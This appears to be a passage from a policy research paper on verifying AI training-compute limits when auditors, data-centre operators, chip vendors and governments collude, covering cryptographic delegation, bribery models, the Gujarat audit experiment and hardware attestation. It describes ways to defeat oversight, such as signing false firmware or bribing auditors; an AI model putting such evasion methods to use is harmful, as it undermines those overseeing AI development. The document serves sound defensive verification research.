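A verifier can look for some failures that several checks share by planting violations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, proposes comparing how often a checker misses planted flaws with how often it misses flaws that the software's builder produced. If the checker does worse on the builder's own flaws, the two probably share a blind spot. In a data centre, a verifier could arrange for a customer to run a harmless job that breaks the declared limits, and see which checks report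 it. This should work well for shared error, but a coalition that recognises the test can report the planted job and keep hiding real violations.

A better way to find coalitions is to investigate directly who controls each party. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit should record who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party, with contracts and payment records as evidence. They limit the independence grade a system can receive if its technical origins are undisclosed. Such a record would expose common ownership and ordinary payments, including many that make auditors dependent on the companies they audit. It would probably miss a secret state order or an infiltrator.

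### The independent cheater and the coalition

An independent cheater weighs its own profit against its risk, but members of a coalition can have different motives. The operator may want a more capable model, the vendor may want sales, and a government behind them may want a military lead. If the members are separate companies, the gain must be large enough to compensate each one for its risk. If one owner controls them all, it has no partners to pay, so even a modest gain may be worth pursuing.

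The coalition also has better tools. Ansari expects commercial cheaters mostly to exploit weak firmware protection or to rearrange their work so that monitoring software misreads it. States can cut into a chip and edit its circuits with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be uneconomic even for them. A colluding vendor can sign false firmware for every chip it has sold to the operator, so even a medium-sized company could compromise thousands of chips without a laboratory.

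The coalition's main weakness is that more people know about the cheating. An operator cheating alone has to fool the auditor and the vendor, but it can keep the plan among its own staff. A coalition has fewer people to fool, but the verifier may later value any member's testimony more than the other members value that member's help.

Penalties are straightforward when one operator broke the rule alone, but with a coalition the verifier must first work out who was involved. Baker and colleagues raise two questions: whether the cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a company had its government's backing. They suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations. Either would normally notice a violation on its own premises or territory before an international verifier did, so failing to report it would suggest complicity. This helps only if the verifier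 has already found the violation by some other route, and an inspectorate may fail to report because it is understaffed rather than corrupt. A government could also report a company late, once the model is finished, and let the company take the punishment.

Collusion also changes the timing of cheating. A company that cheats alone usually wants to sell the result, so it needs the secret to last as long as the product. A coalition that works through hardware has to start much earlier, because the backdoor must be in the design before the factory makes the chips, which may be years before anyone agrees on a compute rule. If a verifier starts vetting vendors only when a treaty comes into force, most of the chips the treaty covers may already be installed.

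### The objection that large conspiracies fall apart

A sceptic might reply that this overestimates conspirators, because hiding a large training run takes engineers, technicians, managers and inspectors, and one of them will talk. The whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose rely partly on insiders coming forward.

Collusion is much harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret known to 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of lasting one year and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five. A secret known to ten people has a 95 per cent chance of lasting five years. The leak rate is invented, but the contrast would remain at any similarly low rate.

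The objection is therefore strongest against a deal between separate companies that involves many employees on each side, such as an operator hiding several halls with the help of a whole inspection team. It is much weaker when only a few people need to take part. Signing false firmware might take a handful of employees with access to the vendor's keys. The engineers who train the forbidden model may not be conspirators, since they can do their jobs without knowing what their employer declared to the regulator.

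Under common ownership, there is no separate partner to defect, though employees of a large company might still talk. Infiltration requires only the infiltrators to keep quiet. Capture and shared error don't depend on secrecy, so the objection that colluders may defect or talk doesn't apply to them.

State compulsion is the hardest case to judge, because a government project may involve thousands of people and still stay hidden. The leak calculation assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk. If they all face the same prison sentence and are watched by the same security service, they are likely to all stay silent, and a thousand potential witnesses may help the verifier little more than a few would.

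## How many honest parties a check needs

If the auditor, operator and vendor all collude, they can make their evidence match, so a verifier needs to know how many dishonest parties a check can tolerate. Cryptographers have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly for a weak computer that checks the work of stronger ones. Some methods require most of the parties to be honest, while others work even if none are. Methods that require fewer honest parties usually require something else, such as keeping the parties from communicating with each other or a verifier that can do part of the work itself.

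### Two liars in separate rooms

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) showed in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* that a verifier can learn the truth from two parties, called provers, when it trusts neither. Both provers have unlimited computing power, and they may agree on any strategy before the questioning starts. After that, neither can message the other or see what the verifier asks the other. The verifier is an ordinary computer that picks its questions at random.

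Ben-Or and colleagues compare the provers to two suspects with a carefully prepared alibi. The interrogator keeps them in separate rooms and asks questions they couldn't have predicted.

Separation matters because a single prover can adjust each answer to the questions it has already heard. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, use a cross-check to prevent this. The verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then picks one at random and repeats it to the other, which doesn't know what else the verifier asked. With 100 questions, a cheating pair might escape detection in a single round 99 per cent of the time, but about 460 rounds would cut its chance of escaping every time to 1 per cent. The provers may talk between rounds but not during one.

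A second prover lets the verifier check harder claims. With one prover, a verifier can check claims in the class PSPACE, which covers problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Babai and colleagues proved that two separated provers extend this to NEXP, a class whose written proofs can be far too long for the verifier to read. Most computer scientists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it. Adding a third prover doesn't let the verifier check any further claims.

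A data centre rarely meets the theorem's conditions. The verifier must keep its random choices secret, and an operator and a vendor who are both online can compare the verifier's questions before answering. People are easier to separate than servers. For example, an inspector could interview the operator's night manager and the vendor's repair technician at the same time in different rooms.

Even then, the theorem covers only mathematical claims. The cross-check forces the provers to stick to one story, and if the claim is false, the verifier's other tests are likely to find an error in any such story. But a false story about what happened in a building may contain no such error. If the manager and the technician have memorised the same invented maintenance log, questioning them separately won't expose the lie.

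### One honest server among several

Refereed delegation needs one honest party but no walls. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described a practical version in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), with a fuller account in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client sends the same computation to several servers and can determine the correct answer if at least one of them is honest, without knowing in advance which one. With two servers, it works as follows:

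1. The client gives both servers the same program, data and starting state.
2. Each server runs the program and returns a hash of its result. If the hashes match, the client accepts the result.
3. If they differ, the servers must have diverged at some step, because they started from the same state. The client asks each for a hash of its state halfway through. If those hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first.
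4. The client keeps halving the disputed part. For a program with a million steps, 20 rounds leave a single step.
5. The client runs that step itself and rejects any server that got it wrong.

The method assumes that nobody can find two different states with the same hash. Under that assumption, an honest server wins every dispute, no matter how many dishonest servers oppose it, because the client settles disputes by calculation rather than by vote.

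*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks for the company Gensyn. One training step of a large model is still too much work for a weak client, so Verde narrows the dispute further, to one operation within the step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee then needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Servers that save 20 checkpoints at each level repeat less than 6 per cent of the training during a dispute.

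Honest servers must also produce bit-for-bit identical results, or the client may reject an honest one. Different GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes them use the same order. It increased training time for a one-billion-parameter model by 67 per cent on one type of Nvidia GPU and by 374 per cent on an older type. The 2025 version supported only one GPU per server, while large training runs can use thousands of chips.

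The more serious weakness for compute rules is in step 2. If both servers return the same false result, the client accepts it without a dispute. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of providers that are unlikely to collude or to fail for a shared reason, such as renting from the same data centre.

Two provers with conflicting goals may be able to replace an honest one. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, consider a verifier that must choose the better of two AI models, with two provers that might each promote a different one. If one prover is honest, the verifier needs to check only one disputed answer against reality, for example with a single laboratory experiment on a protein. To be as accurate with only one prover, it would have to check almost every possible case. They add that such methods often seem to work even when both provers are self-interested,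 as long as their goals conflict. Two hostile states might meet that condition, but two AI companies that both want a higher training limit would not, even if they compete for customers.

### Votes and their thresholds

Some systems settle disputes by vote. *EigenAI* describes one in which the operator publishes an encrypted record of each request to an AI model and of the model's output. If somebody challenges the record, each member of a committee reruns the request and votes on whether its own output matches the operator's exactly. Votes are weighted by stake, the money that members have deposited and can lose. The design assumes that honest members hold at least two thirds of the stake during any challenge.

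An output stands if at least two thirds of the votes confirm it. Otherwise, the operator loses its deposit and the committee's majority output replaces the original. These rules give a coalition more power at each of three thresholds:

| Coalition's share of the votes | What the coalition can do |
|---|---|
| More than one third | Have an honest operator fined |
| More than half | Also replace a correct output with a false one |
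| Two thirds or more | Also confirm an ally's false output, so that the ally pays no fine |

*EigenAI* points out that one honest committee member is enough to detect fraud, because honest reruns always match. But the other members may outvote that member, whereas in refereed delegation it would win the dispute.

The difference is large even when corruption is random. If nine checkers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of being corrupt, at least five will be corrupt about 10 per cent of the time, enough to defeat a simple majority vote. All nine will be corrupt only about once in 50,000 cases. However, if there is also a 5 per cent chance that one owner controls all nine, both the majority vote and a check that needs only one honest checker fail at least 5 per cent of the time.

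EigenAI's committee also depends on a single chip vendor. Outputs match only on the same type of GPU, so the operator and every committee member must use identical chips (Nvidia H100s in the published tests). A vendor that could make its chips return false results might therefore control every vote without bribing any members.

As a last resort, *EigenAI* suggests a "social fork", in which the people who put up the deposits agree to overturn a false result and punish those who approved it. They would first have to learn that the result was false. Because the requests are encrypted, they would probably have to hear this from the customer, who may be part of the coalition.

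Random selection makes it harder to bribe a checker in advance. In Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido's *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022), the client commits to a secret number by sending its hash, and the server then replies with its own number. The sum of the two selects a checker from a list, so neither side can control the choice alone. A server that is wrongly accused can appeal to two more random checkers, and so on through the list, but the appeals reliably protect it only if more than half of the available checkers are outside the coalition. Regulators could assign auditors to data centres in the same way, although an operator that controlled most of the list would still usually get an auditor it controlled.

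### Paying a colluder to betray the others

Counter-collusion contracts use money to split a coalition. Dong and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2017 that creates a prisoner's dilemma with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold deposits and pay them out automatically. Two servers would both gain by returning the same false result, but each can gain more by betraying the other. The scheme needs a verifier that can rerun the servers' computation to find out who lied.

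Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido give payoff formulas for a similar arrangement. Suppose that two checkers, A and B, each earn $10,000 for a report. Honest work costs $6,000 and an invented report costs $1,000. If the reports differ, the liar loses its fee, pays a fine of $20,000 and pays the honest checker a bounty of $10,000. In thousands of dollars, the results are:

| | B is honest | B lies |
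|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 14, B loses 31 |
| A lies | A loses 31, B gets 14 | A gets 9, B gets 9 |

If B is honest, A does better by being honest too. If B lies, A gets 14 by being honest and betraying B, but only 9 by lying too. Honesty is A's best choice either way, and the same is true for B. This works as long as the bounty is larger than the amount saved by lying, which is 5 here.

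Now suppose one company owns both checkers. It cares only about their combined payoff, which is 8 if both are honest, −17 if one betrays the other, and 18 if both lie, so it will tell both to lie. Raising the bounty makes no difference, because the owner would be paying itself. Raising the fine doesn't help either, because the owner can make sure the reports never differ.

A government can defeat the scheme without owning any part of it by threatening to jail anyone who takes the bounty. Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido assume that every participant tries to maximise its own payoff, and the threat changes those payoffs. It only has to outweigh the gain of 5 that a colluder gets from betrayal.

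Separate companies can also deter betrayal. Each could promise to pay its partner 6 if it betrays them. A traitor would then end up with 8 instead of 14, less than the 9 it gets by staying loyal. Companies that expect to work together for years may not need such a promise, because betrayal gains them 5 once, while collusion earns them 5 more than honesty on every later job.

### When all the evidence passes through the coalition

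If the auditor, operator and vendor are all colluding, and everything the verifier sees comes from them, the verifier can't tell whether a data centre did only its declared work or also trained a forbidden model. The colluders can send the same records, signed with the same keys, in either case.

This limits every method of analysing the evidence, because the verifier must be equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases:

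P(alarm | cheating) = P(alarm | honest)

A verifier that wrongly accuses 2 per cent of honest operators will catch 2 per cent of these cheats. It can catch more only by accusing more honest operators.

The argument assumes that the coalition can produce every piece of evidence an honest operator could. A coalition that holds the signing keys can produce any signature, but nobody can feasibly construct a convincing proof of a false statement if the proof system is sound. *How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) uses ideas from multi-prover proofs to let a client check a single untrusted server's result in far less time than the computation took. Instead of separated provers, the method needs a cryptographic tool that lets a client look up a database entry without revealing which one. Zero-knowledge proofs can give a similar guarantee while keeping the data secret, but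 they still require too much computation for large training runs.

A verifier that checks a proof on its own machine doesn't need the operator, vendor or auditor to be honest. But the proof covers only the computation it describes. An operator can prove that certain code and data produced a certain model, and the proof is equally valid whether the other chips in the building were idle or training something else. Proofs help with two of the four subgoals that Baker and colleagues set out, which are to show that declared work is described accurately and that it complies with the rule. They can't show that known clusters did no undeclared work or that no unknown clusters exist.

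The verifier could try to rule out other work by subtracting the time the proved work needed from the total time available on the chips. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the proved work needed 648,000, at most 72,000 are left for anything else. But someone has to count the chips, and the time each job needs depends on their real speed. If the auditor leaves out a rack or the vendor understates the chips' speed, the result is wrong even though every proof is valid.

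### Who checks the checkers

A verifier that doubts its auditor can appoint a second auditor to check the first, but it may then need a third to check the second. This regress continues as long as each new checker must be trusted in the same way as the last. It can end when the verifier can do some of the checking itself.

In refereed delegation, the chain of checks ends with one step that the client runs. Arun and colleagues note that the referee can keep splitting a disputed operation into smaller ones. In principle, this could reduce the dispute to a single multiplication, which an inspector could check on an old computer from a different vendor. EigenAI relies on votes instead. The committee checks the operator, and the people behind the deposits can overrule the committee, but nobody checks those people.

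A verifier may need to trust quite little to check compute rules. It needs a simple computer of its own to check hashes, proofs and disputed steps, and random numbers that the coalition can't predict, both of which are cheap. It also needs at least one observation of the site that doesn't pass through the coalition, such as a chip count by its own employee or a reading from its own power meter. The observation doesn't have to be precise, but it must be able to come out differently if the reported history is false. A chip count in a known hall would reveal an extra rack there, but not a second data centre in another city.

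Two states that check each other would each need their own trusted equipment, since neither has reason to trust the other's. Cankaya and colleagues base their traffic-recording system on this principle.

Someone still has to install the meter or count the chips, and a coalition can bribe that person. The verifier could send two inspectors who report separately, so that if one lies, the other's honest report will reveal a disagreement. But the verifier can't resolve a disagreement about the number of racks by recalculating, as it could if two servers disagreed about a calculation. It has to send someone back to count again, and by then the operator may have moved the racks.

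## Auditors who depend on the company they audit

A coalition may have to offer a bribe to influence an inspector sent by the verifier. An auditor who works for the operator is easier to influence, even without any mention of a bribe, because the operator already pays the fee and can offer more work next year. An auditor who wants the next contract might accept a weak explanation for a missing log, or spend the afternoon in the halls the operator suggests.

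Four questions show how independent an auditor is:

1. Who selects the auditor? A company that makes its own choice can look for a lenient one.
2. Who pays, and does the fee or the next contract depend on the findings?
3. Who sees the report first? An operator that reads a draft before the verifier does can press for changes.
4. Who can dismiss the auditor, or stop the work by withdrawing access?

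The operator has some leverage over the auditor if it is the answer to any of these questions. Under a compute rule, the verifier should ask the same questions about the vendor and about any government that controls the operator. Payment is a problem for Nvidia's planned inspections of overseas data centres, for example, because Nvidia would be inspecting its own customers.

Few auditors do well on all four. In every market known to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) when they wrote *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the audited party hired its own auditor. Public funding solves only part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year in government funding and over 100 technical staff, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). But Ansari points out that it has no legal mandate to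 test models and does so by agreement with developers. A developer that dislikes the results can therefore withhold its next model, even though it has no control over the institute's budget.

### What it takes to outbid a bribe

Economists study this problem using a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who reports to the principal on the agent. Under a compute rule, these are the verifier, the operator and the auditor. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) argued that coalitions among these parties can considerably reduce both supervision and communication. An auditor in a coalition with the operator may look less hard and report less of what it finds.

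Suppose an auditor has found a violation. If the auditor reports it, the operator loses $100 million. If the auditor keeps quiet, there is a 50% chance that someone later finds out, which would cost the auditor $20 million in fines and lost business. Keeping quiet therefore costs the auditor $10 million on average, but it is worth up to $100 million to the operator. Any bribe between those amounts leaves both better off. With a bribe of $50 million, the operator saves $50 million and the auditor gains $40 million on average.

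The verifier can compete by offering a reward for an honest report. An auditor who takes the bribe gives up the reward, so the bribe has to cover the reward as well as the $10 million. Let S be the operator's stake, L the auditor's loss if exposed, q the probability of exposure and R the reward. Bribery stops paying when:

R + qL > S

The reward in this example has to exceed $90 million. Changing the assumptions gives different results:

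| Change | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| None | Over $90 million |
| The operator's stake doubles to $200 million | Over $190 million |
| Exposure becomes certain | Over $80 million |
| Exposure costs the auditor $100 million | Over $50 million |
| Exposure also costs the operator its $100 million | Over $40 million |

The original figure assumes that the operator keeps its gain even if the auditor's lie is exposed, as it might with a model already copied abroad. If exposure also costs the operator the full $100 million, the bribe buys only a one-half chance of escape, worth $50 million. The verifier then needs to offer no reward once the probability of exposure passes about 83 per cent. Checking the auditor's work may therefore be much cheaper than outbidding the operator, as long as the penalty still hurts even if the lie is exposed late.

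When an operator cheats alone, a regulator can make up for a low chance of detection by raising the fine. But if the auditor is corruptible, a higher fine also raises the bribe the operator is willing to pay. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) derived this result for shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. In its model, auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But the harshest possible deterrence is undesirable, even when auditing is free and punishment is unlimited, because it makes preventing collusion more expensive.

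Kofman and Lawarree also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. A verifier would gladly pay for an auditor it knew would never collude. In practice, it may not know which auditors are honest. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) addresses this problem. To deter bribery, the verifier must reward honest and dishonest auditors alike. If one auditor in ten would take a bribe and all ten find violations, the verifier in the example pays over $900 million to get one extra honest report. It might reasonably prefer to tolerate some bribery and accept weaker deterrence.

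The verifier could fund these rewards from the operators' penalties. But an auditor that earns $90 million for each violation it reports has a strong motive to invent one.

A bribe can also come before the inspection. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish agreements to misreport a finding from payments for not looking. An auditor who never entered a hall has no finding to suppress, and an investigator may struggle to tell whether the auditor was bribed or short of time, so the probability of exposure may be far below one half. Bac and Kucuksenel show that a principal can ignore payments for not looking if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Searching a large data centre thoroughly is expensive, so a verifier shouldn't assume that this condition holds.

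### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hires a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost an estimated 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Duflo and colleagues inferred from this gap that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

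They tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants couldn't shop for a lenient one.
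- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges never audited these plants themselves.
- In the second year, they tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

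Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, which the auditors of those plants didn't expect. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the colleges found only 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

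The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the particle limit, where the colleges found 14 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In Gujarat, changing the incentives was enough to change how the same firms reported.

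Plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than in the comparison group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters.

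The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. The reform also did little about plants that avoided audits altogether, as roughly 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted no report in a given year.

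Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each change contributed, because they introduced most of them together. Bonuses came a year later, and reported pollution rose sharply then at the plants where they applied, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. The changes also reinforce one another. With higher pay alone, an auditor could simply pocket the money or hand part of it back to the plant. Auditors who want to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if repeat readings were the only change.

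Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with consistent findings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied hospital purchasing during a crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires and found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

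### From factories to data centres

A factory that pollutes too much today will probably still do so in ten days, so a second reading can expose a false first one, but a forbidden training run may have finished by then. Repeat visits to a data centre will therefore work better for checking things that last, such as racks, cables and records that the operator has already committed to, than for checking what the chips were doing during the first visit.

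AI audits also involve much more money. In Gujarat, the gap between the best and worst pay was 17,500 rupees, or about $350, per audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that a moderately thorough audit of an AI company would cost $1 million or more. An auditor that did ten of these a year at a profit of 20 per cent would need ten years to earn the $20 million it stands to lose in the bribery example. The operator could offer several times that amount, so the threat of losing a licence may not deter the auditor from taking a bribe.

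Gujarat also had a reasonable choice of auditors, with 42 firms at work in the first year and 34 in the second. Brundage and colleagues think only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. With so few organisations, an operator can build good relations with all of them before any is assigned at random.

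A small market makes financial independence harder too. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. An auditor needs at least 11 clients to keep each below 10 per cent, and few companies are at the frontier of AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other clients. Staff without a conflict of interest are also hard to find, because many of the experts hold shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the audited company but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

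### Who hires AI auditors now

Most outside testing of advanced AI is voluntary. Developers and evaluators negotiate confidential contracts, and the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Developers can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Philanthropy and AI companies both fund this testing, but evaluators funded by foundations still need the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to avoid losing access to future models.

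Some recent practices are better. METR has read the unredacted version of a company's safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure helps a verifier decide how much weight to give a report, but it doesn't reduce the dependence.

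The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Developers search for the assessors themselves, and they can also decline to sign the code. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese AI companies were among those that hadn't signed.

All these arrangements focus mainly on models. An evaluator who tests a finished model remotely may learn a lot about its abilities, but can't see how many chips trained it or what the developer's other chips were doing. Even a fully independent model test would therefore do little to show whether the developer kept to a limit on training compute.

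### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Higher levels require more access and stricter independence:

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What the audit can still miss | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, including undisclosed training runs | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
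| 2, moderate | At least several months, $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Waiting periods for staff who change sides, income from several clients, published terms |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Collusion among several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware supply | Payment from a source other than the audited company |
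| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography | Several separately selected teams, probably with government involvement |

Auditors have already run pilots at level 1. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible and might become so only in 2027, even with large and prompt investment.

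At the lower levels, auditors will probably have to take a company's word for how much compute it used. Level 3 adds compute accounting, which tracks the use of computing power closely enough to reveal large undisclosed training runs. An auditor at this level still assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. An auditor, operator and chip vendor who collude can make both assumptions false.

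Only level 4 is meant to detect active deception by an opponent with ample resources. Auditors would inspect buildings at short notice, destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering and offer bounties to whistleblowers who reveal unreported compute. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same company. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and think it may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

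The rule that someone other than the operator must pay the auditor appears only at level 3, so the operator may pay for every audit that existing methods can support. Separate payment doesn't depend on advanced technology, and the Gujarat experiment introduced it with a central fund, so a regulator could require it for level 1 audits today. Brundage and colleagues want progress on alternative ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, before the industry grows much further, but they don't yet recommend a particular one.

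Auditors could instead be paid by insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers or a levy on the industry. Insurers seem promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This works less well for compute rules, because a secret training run above a legal limit may never lead to an insurance claim, so the insurer may lose nothing by missing it. A regulator's fund or an industry levy seems a better fit, provided that the companies paying the levy don't control how the money is spent.

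### The case for staying close to the company

A developer could object that strictly independent auditors would get little access. Companies worry about leaks and are more willing to open their systems to people they know. Trask and colleagues observe that access to the weights of leading models tends to go to evaluators with close ties to the owner, such as its employees. They knew of no outside evaluator who had received an unprotected copy of such weights to keep a test secret from the developer.

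An auditor needs the company's cooperation, because its engineers have to explain the logs and its technicians have to open the racks. When an evaluator is on the company's payroll, the company also chooses them, pays them, hears their findings first and can fire them. The company can cooperate with an audit without having any of these powers. Banks and manufacturers already show confidential material to outsiders under strict conditions, and Brundage and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI, such as on-site work and legal penalties for leaks.

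Another proposal is for auditors to draw a negative conclusion when an operator refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. This discourages operators from refusing. Someone other than the operator must decide whether a reason is good, because an operator can describe almost any room as too sensitive to enter.

If an auditor working on site uses a computer supplied by the operator, the operator may be able to see which records the auditor opens and prepare the next ones. Brundage and colleagues say that secure test environments should prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. In compute audits, the same protection should cover the auditor's choice of records and halls.

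Sealed computing environments can reduce an auditor's need for a close relationship with the company. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, the evaluator and the developer each check which software is running before they upload anything, so neither has to rely on the other's check. The party that launches the environment gets one special privilege, the power to switch it off. If the developer launches it, the developer can end an audit that is going badly. The evaluator can prevent this by launching and paying for the environment, though the developer can still refuse to upload the model. The method protects a test of a particular model and doesn't help an auditor search a building.

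### When auditor and operator answer to one government

Rotating auditors and paying them centrally weaken the tie between an auditor and the operator it audits. If the auditor and operator answer to the same government, neither reform affects their connection through that government.

If every auditor on the list takes orders from the government that owns the operator, rotation only replaces one compromised auditor with another. Rotation was also a weak protection in Gujarat, where false reporting was widespread despite the old three-year limit.

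Central payment fails because the fund and the operator's budget belong to the same owner. In the bribery example, the government would have to pay an auditor more than $90 million to reveal its own violation. A foreign verifier could offer the reward instead, but the government can threaten the auditor with prison. If P is the amount of money that would make up for that punishment, the reward must satisfy:

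R > S + P − qL

The government can also reduce q, the chance that anyone exposes a false report, because it controls the police and the courts that would investigate. If q falls to zero, the reward has to exceed $100 million plus whatever the auditor would want for going to prison. Many people would refuse any reward, especially if their families live in the country.

Repeat checks have the same weakness. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, the colleges doing the repeat checks might have begun to collude with the auditors if the experiment had run longer. A government that controls both the auditors and those who recheck their work can arrange such collusion from the start.

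Courts sometimes act independently of the rest of the government, however. Gujarat's High Court created the audit system because ordinary inspections seemed to be failing, and it refused when industry later asked it to abolish the audits. Where courts are that independent, an auditor who answers to a judge may be able to report a violation by a state-owned operator. A domestic regulator or the public can reasonably give such a report some weight. A rival state would find it harder to tell whether the court was really independent, and would have little reason to risk relying on the report.

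For treaties, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the highest level of assurance may need auditors from several jurisdictions. At least one would have to be someone the operator's government can't appoint, pay or punish. An inspector from a rival state would meet that condition, but would answer to a government that may have its own reasons to report a violation.

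## Hardware vendors that can falsify what chips report

An inspector from a rival state can count racks without trusting anyone in the building. To learn what the chips were computing, the inspector would usually need the chips' signed records, which are only as reliable as the vendor that made the chips. Unlike a corrupt auditor, who has to lie at every visit, a corrupt vendor can design the falsification once and build it into every chip before delivery.

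### From the factory key to the verifier

Attestation is a chip's signed statement about itself. In Intel and AMD processors, according to Trask and colleagues, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip derives its private signing key from them. A signature proves that a statement came from the chip only if those numbers exist nowhere else, and a verifier can't tell years later whether the manufacturer kept a copy.

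The vendor also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain company Flashbots, stresses that a verifier must know that the key belongs to the expected hardware. The verifier relies on the vendor for this, but the vendor could just as easily certify a key it generated on a laptop.

When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the processor signs the hashes. Outsiders can rebuild the upper layers from public source code and check that the hashes match. This part of the chain holds up well against collusion, because a single honest rebuilder can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch. But nobody outside the vendor can rebuild the lowest layers, because the security processor's firmware and the microcode, which translates instructions into operations on the silicon, are closed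 source. A vendor could sign firmware that reports the hash of permitted software regardless of what is running.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists what users have to take on trust about the circuit beneath the firmware: that its design is secure, that the factory followed the design, and that nobody leaked the root of trust during manufacture. Vendors publish descriptions of their designs, but outsiders can't learn every detail.

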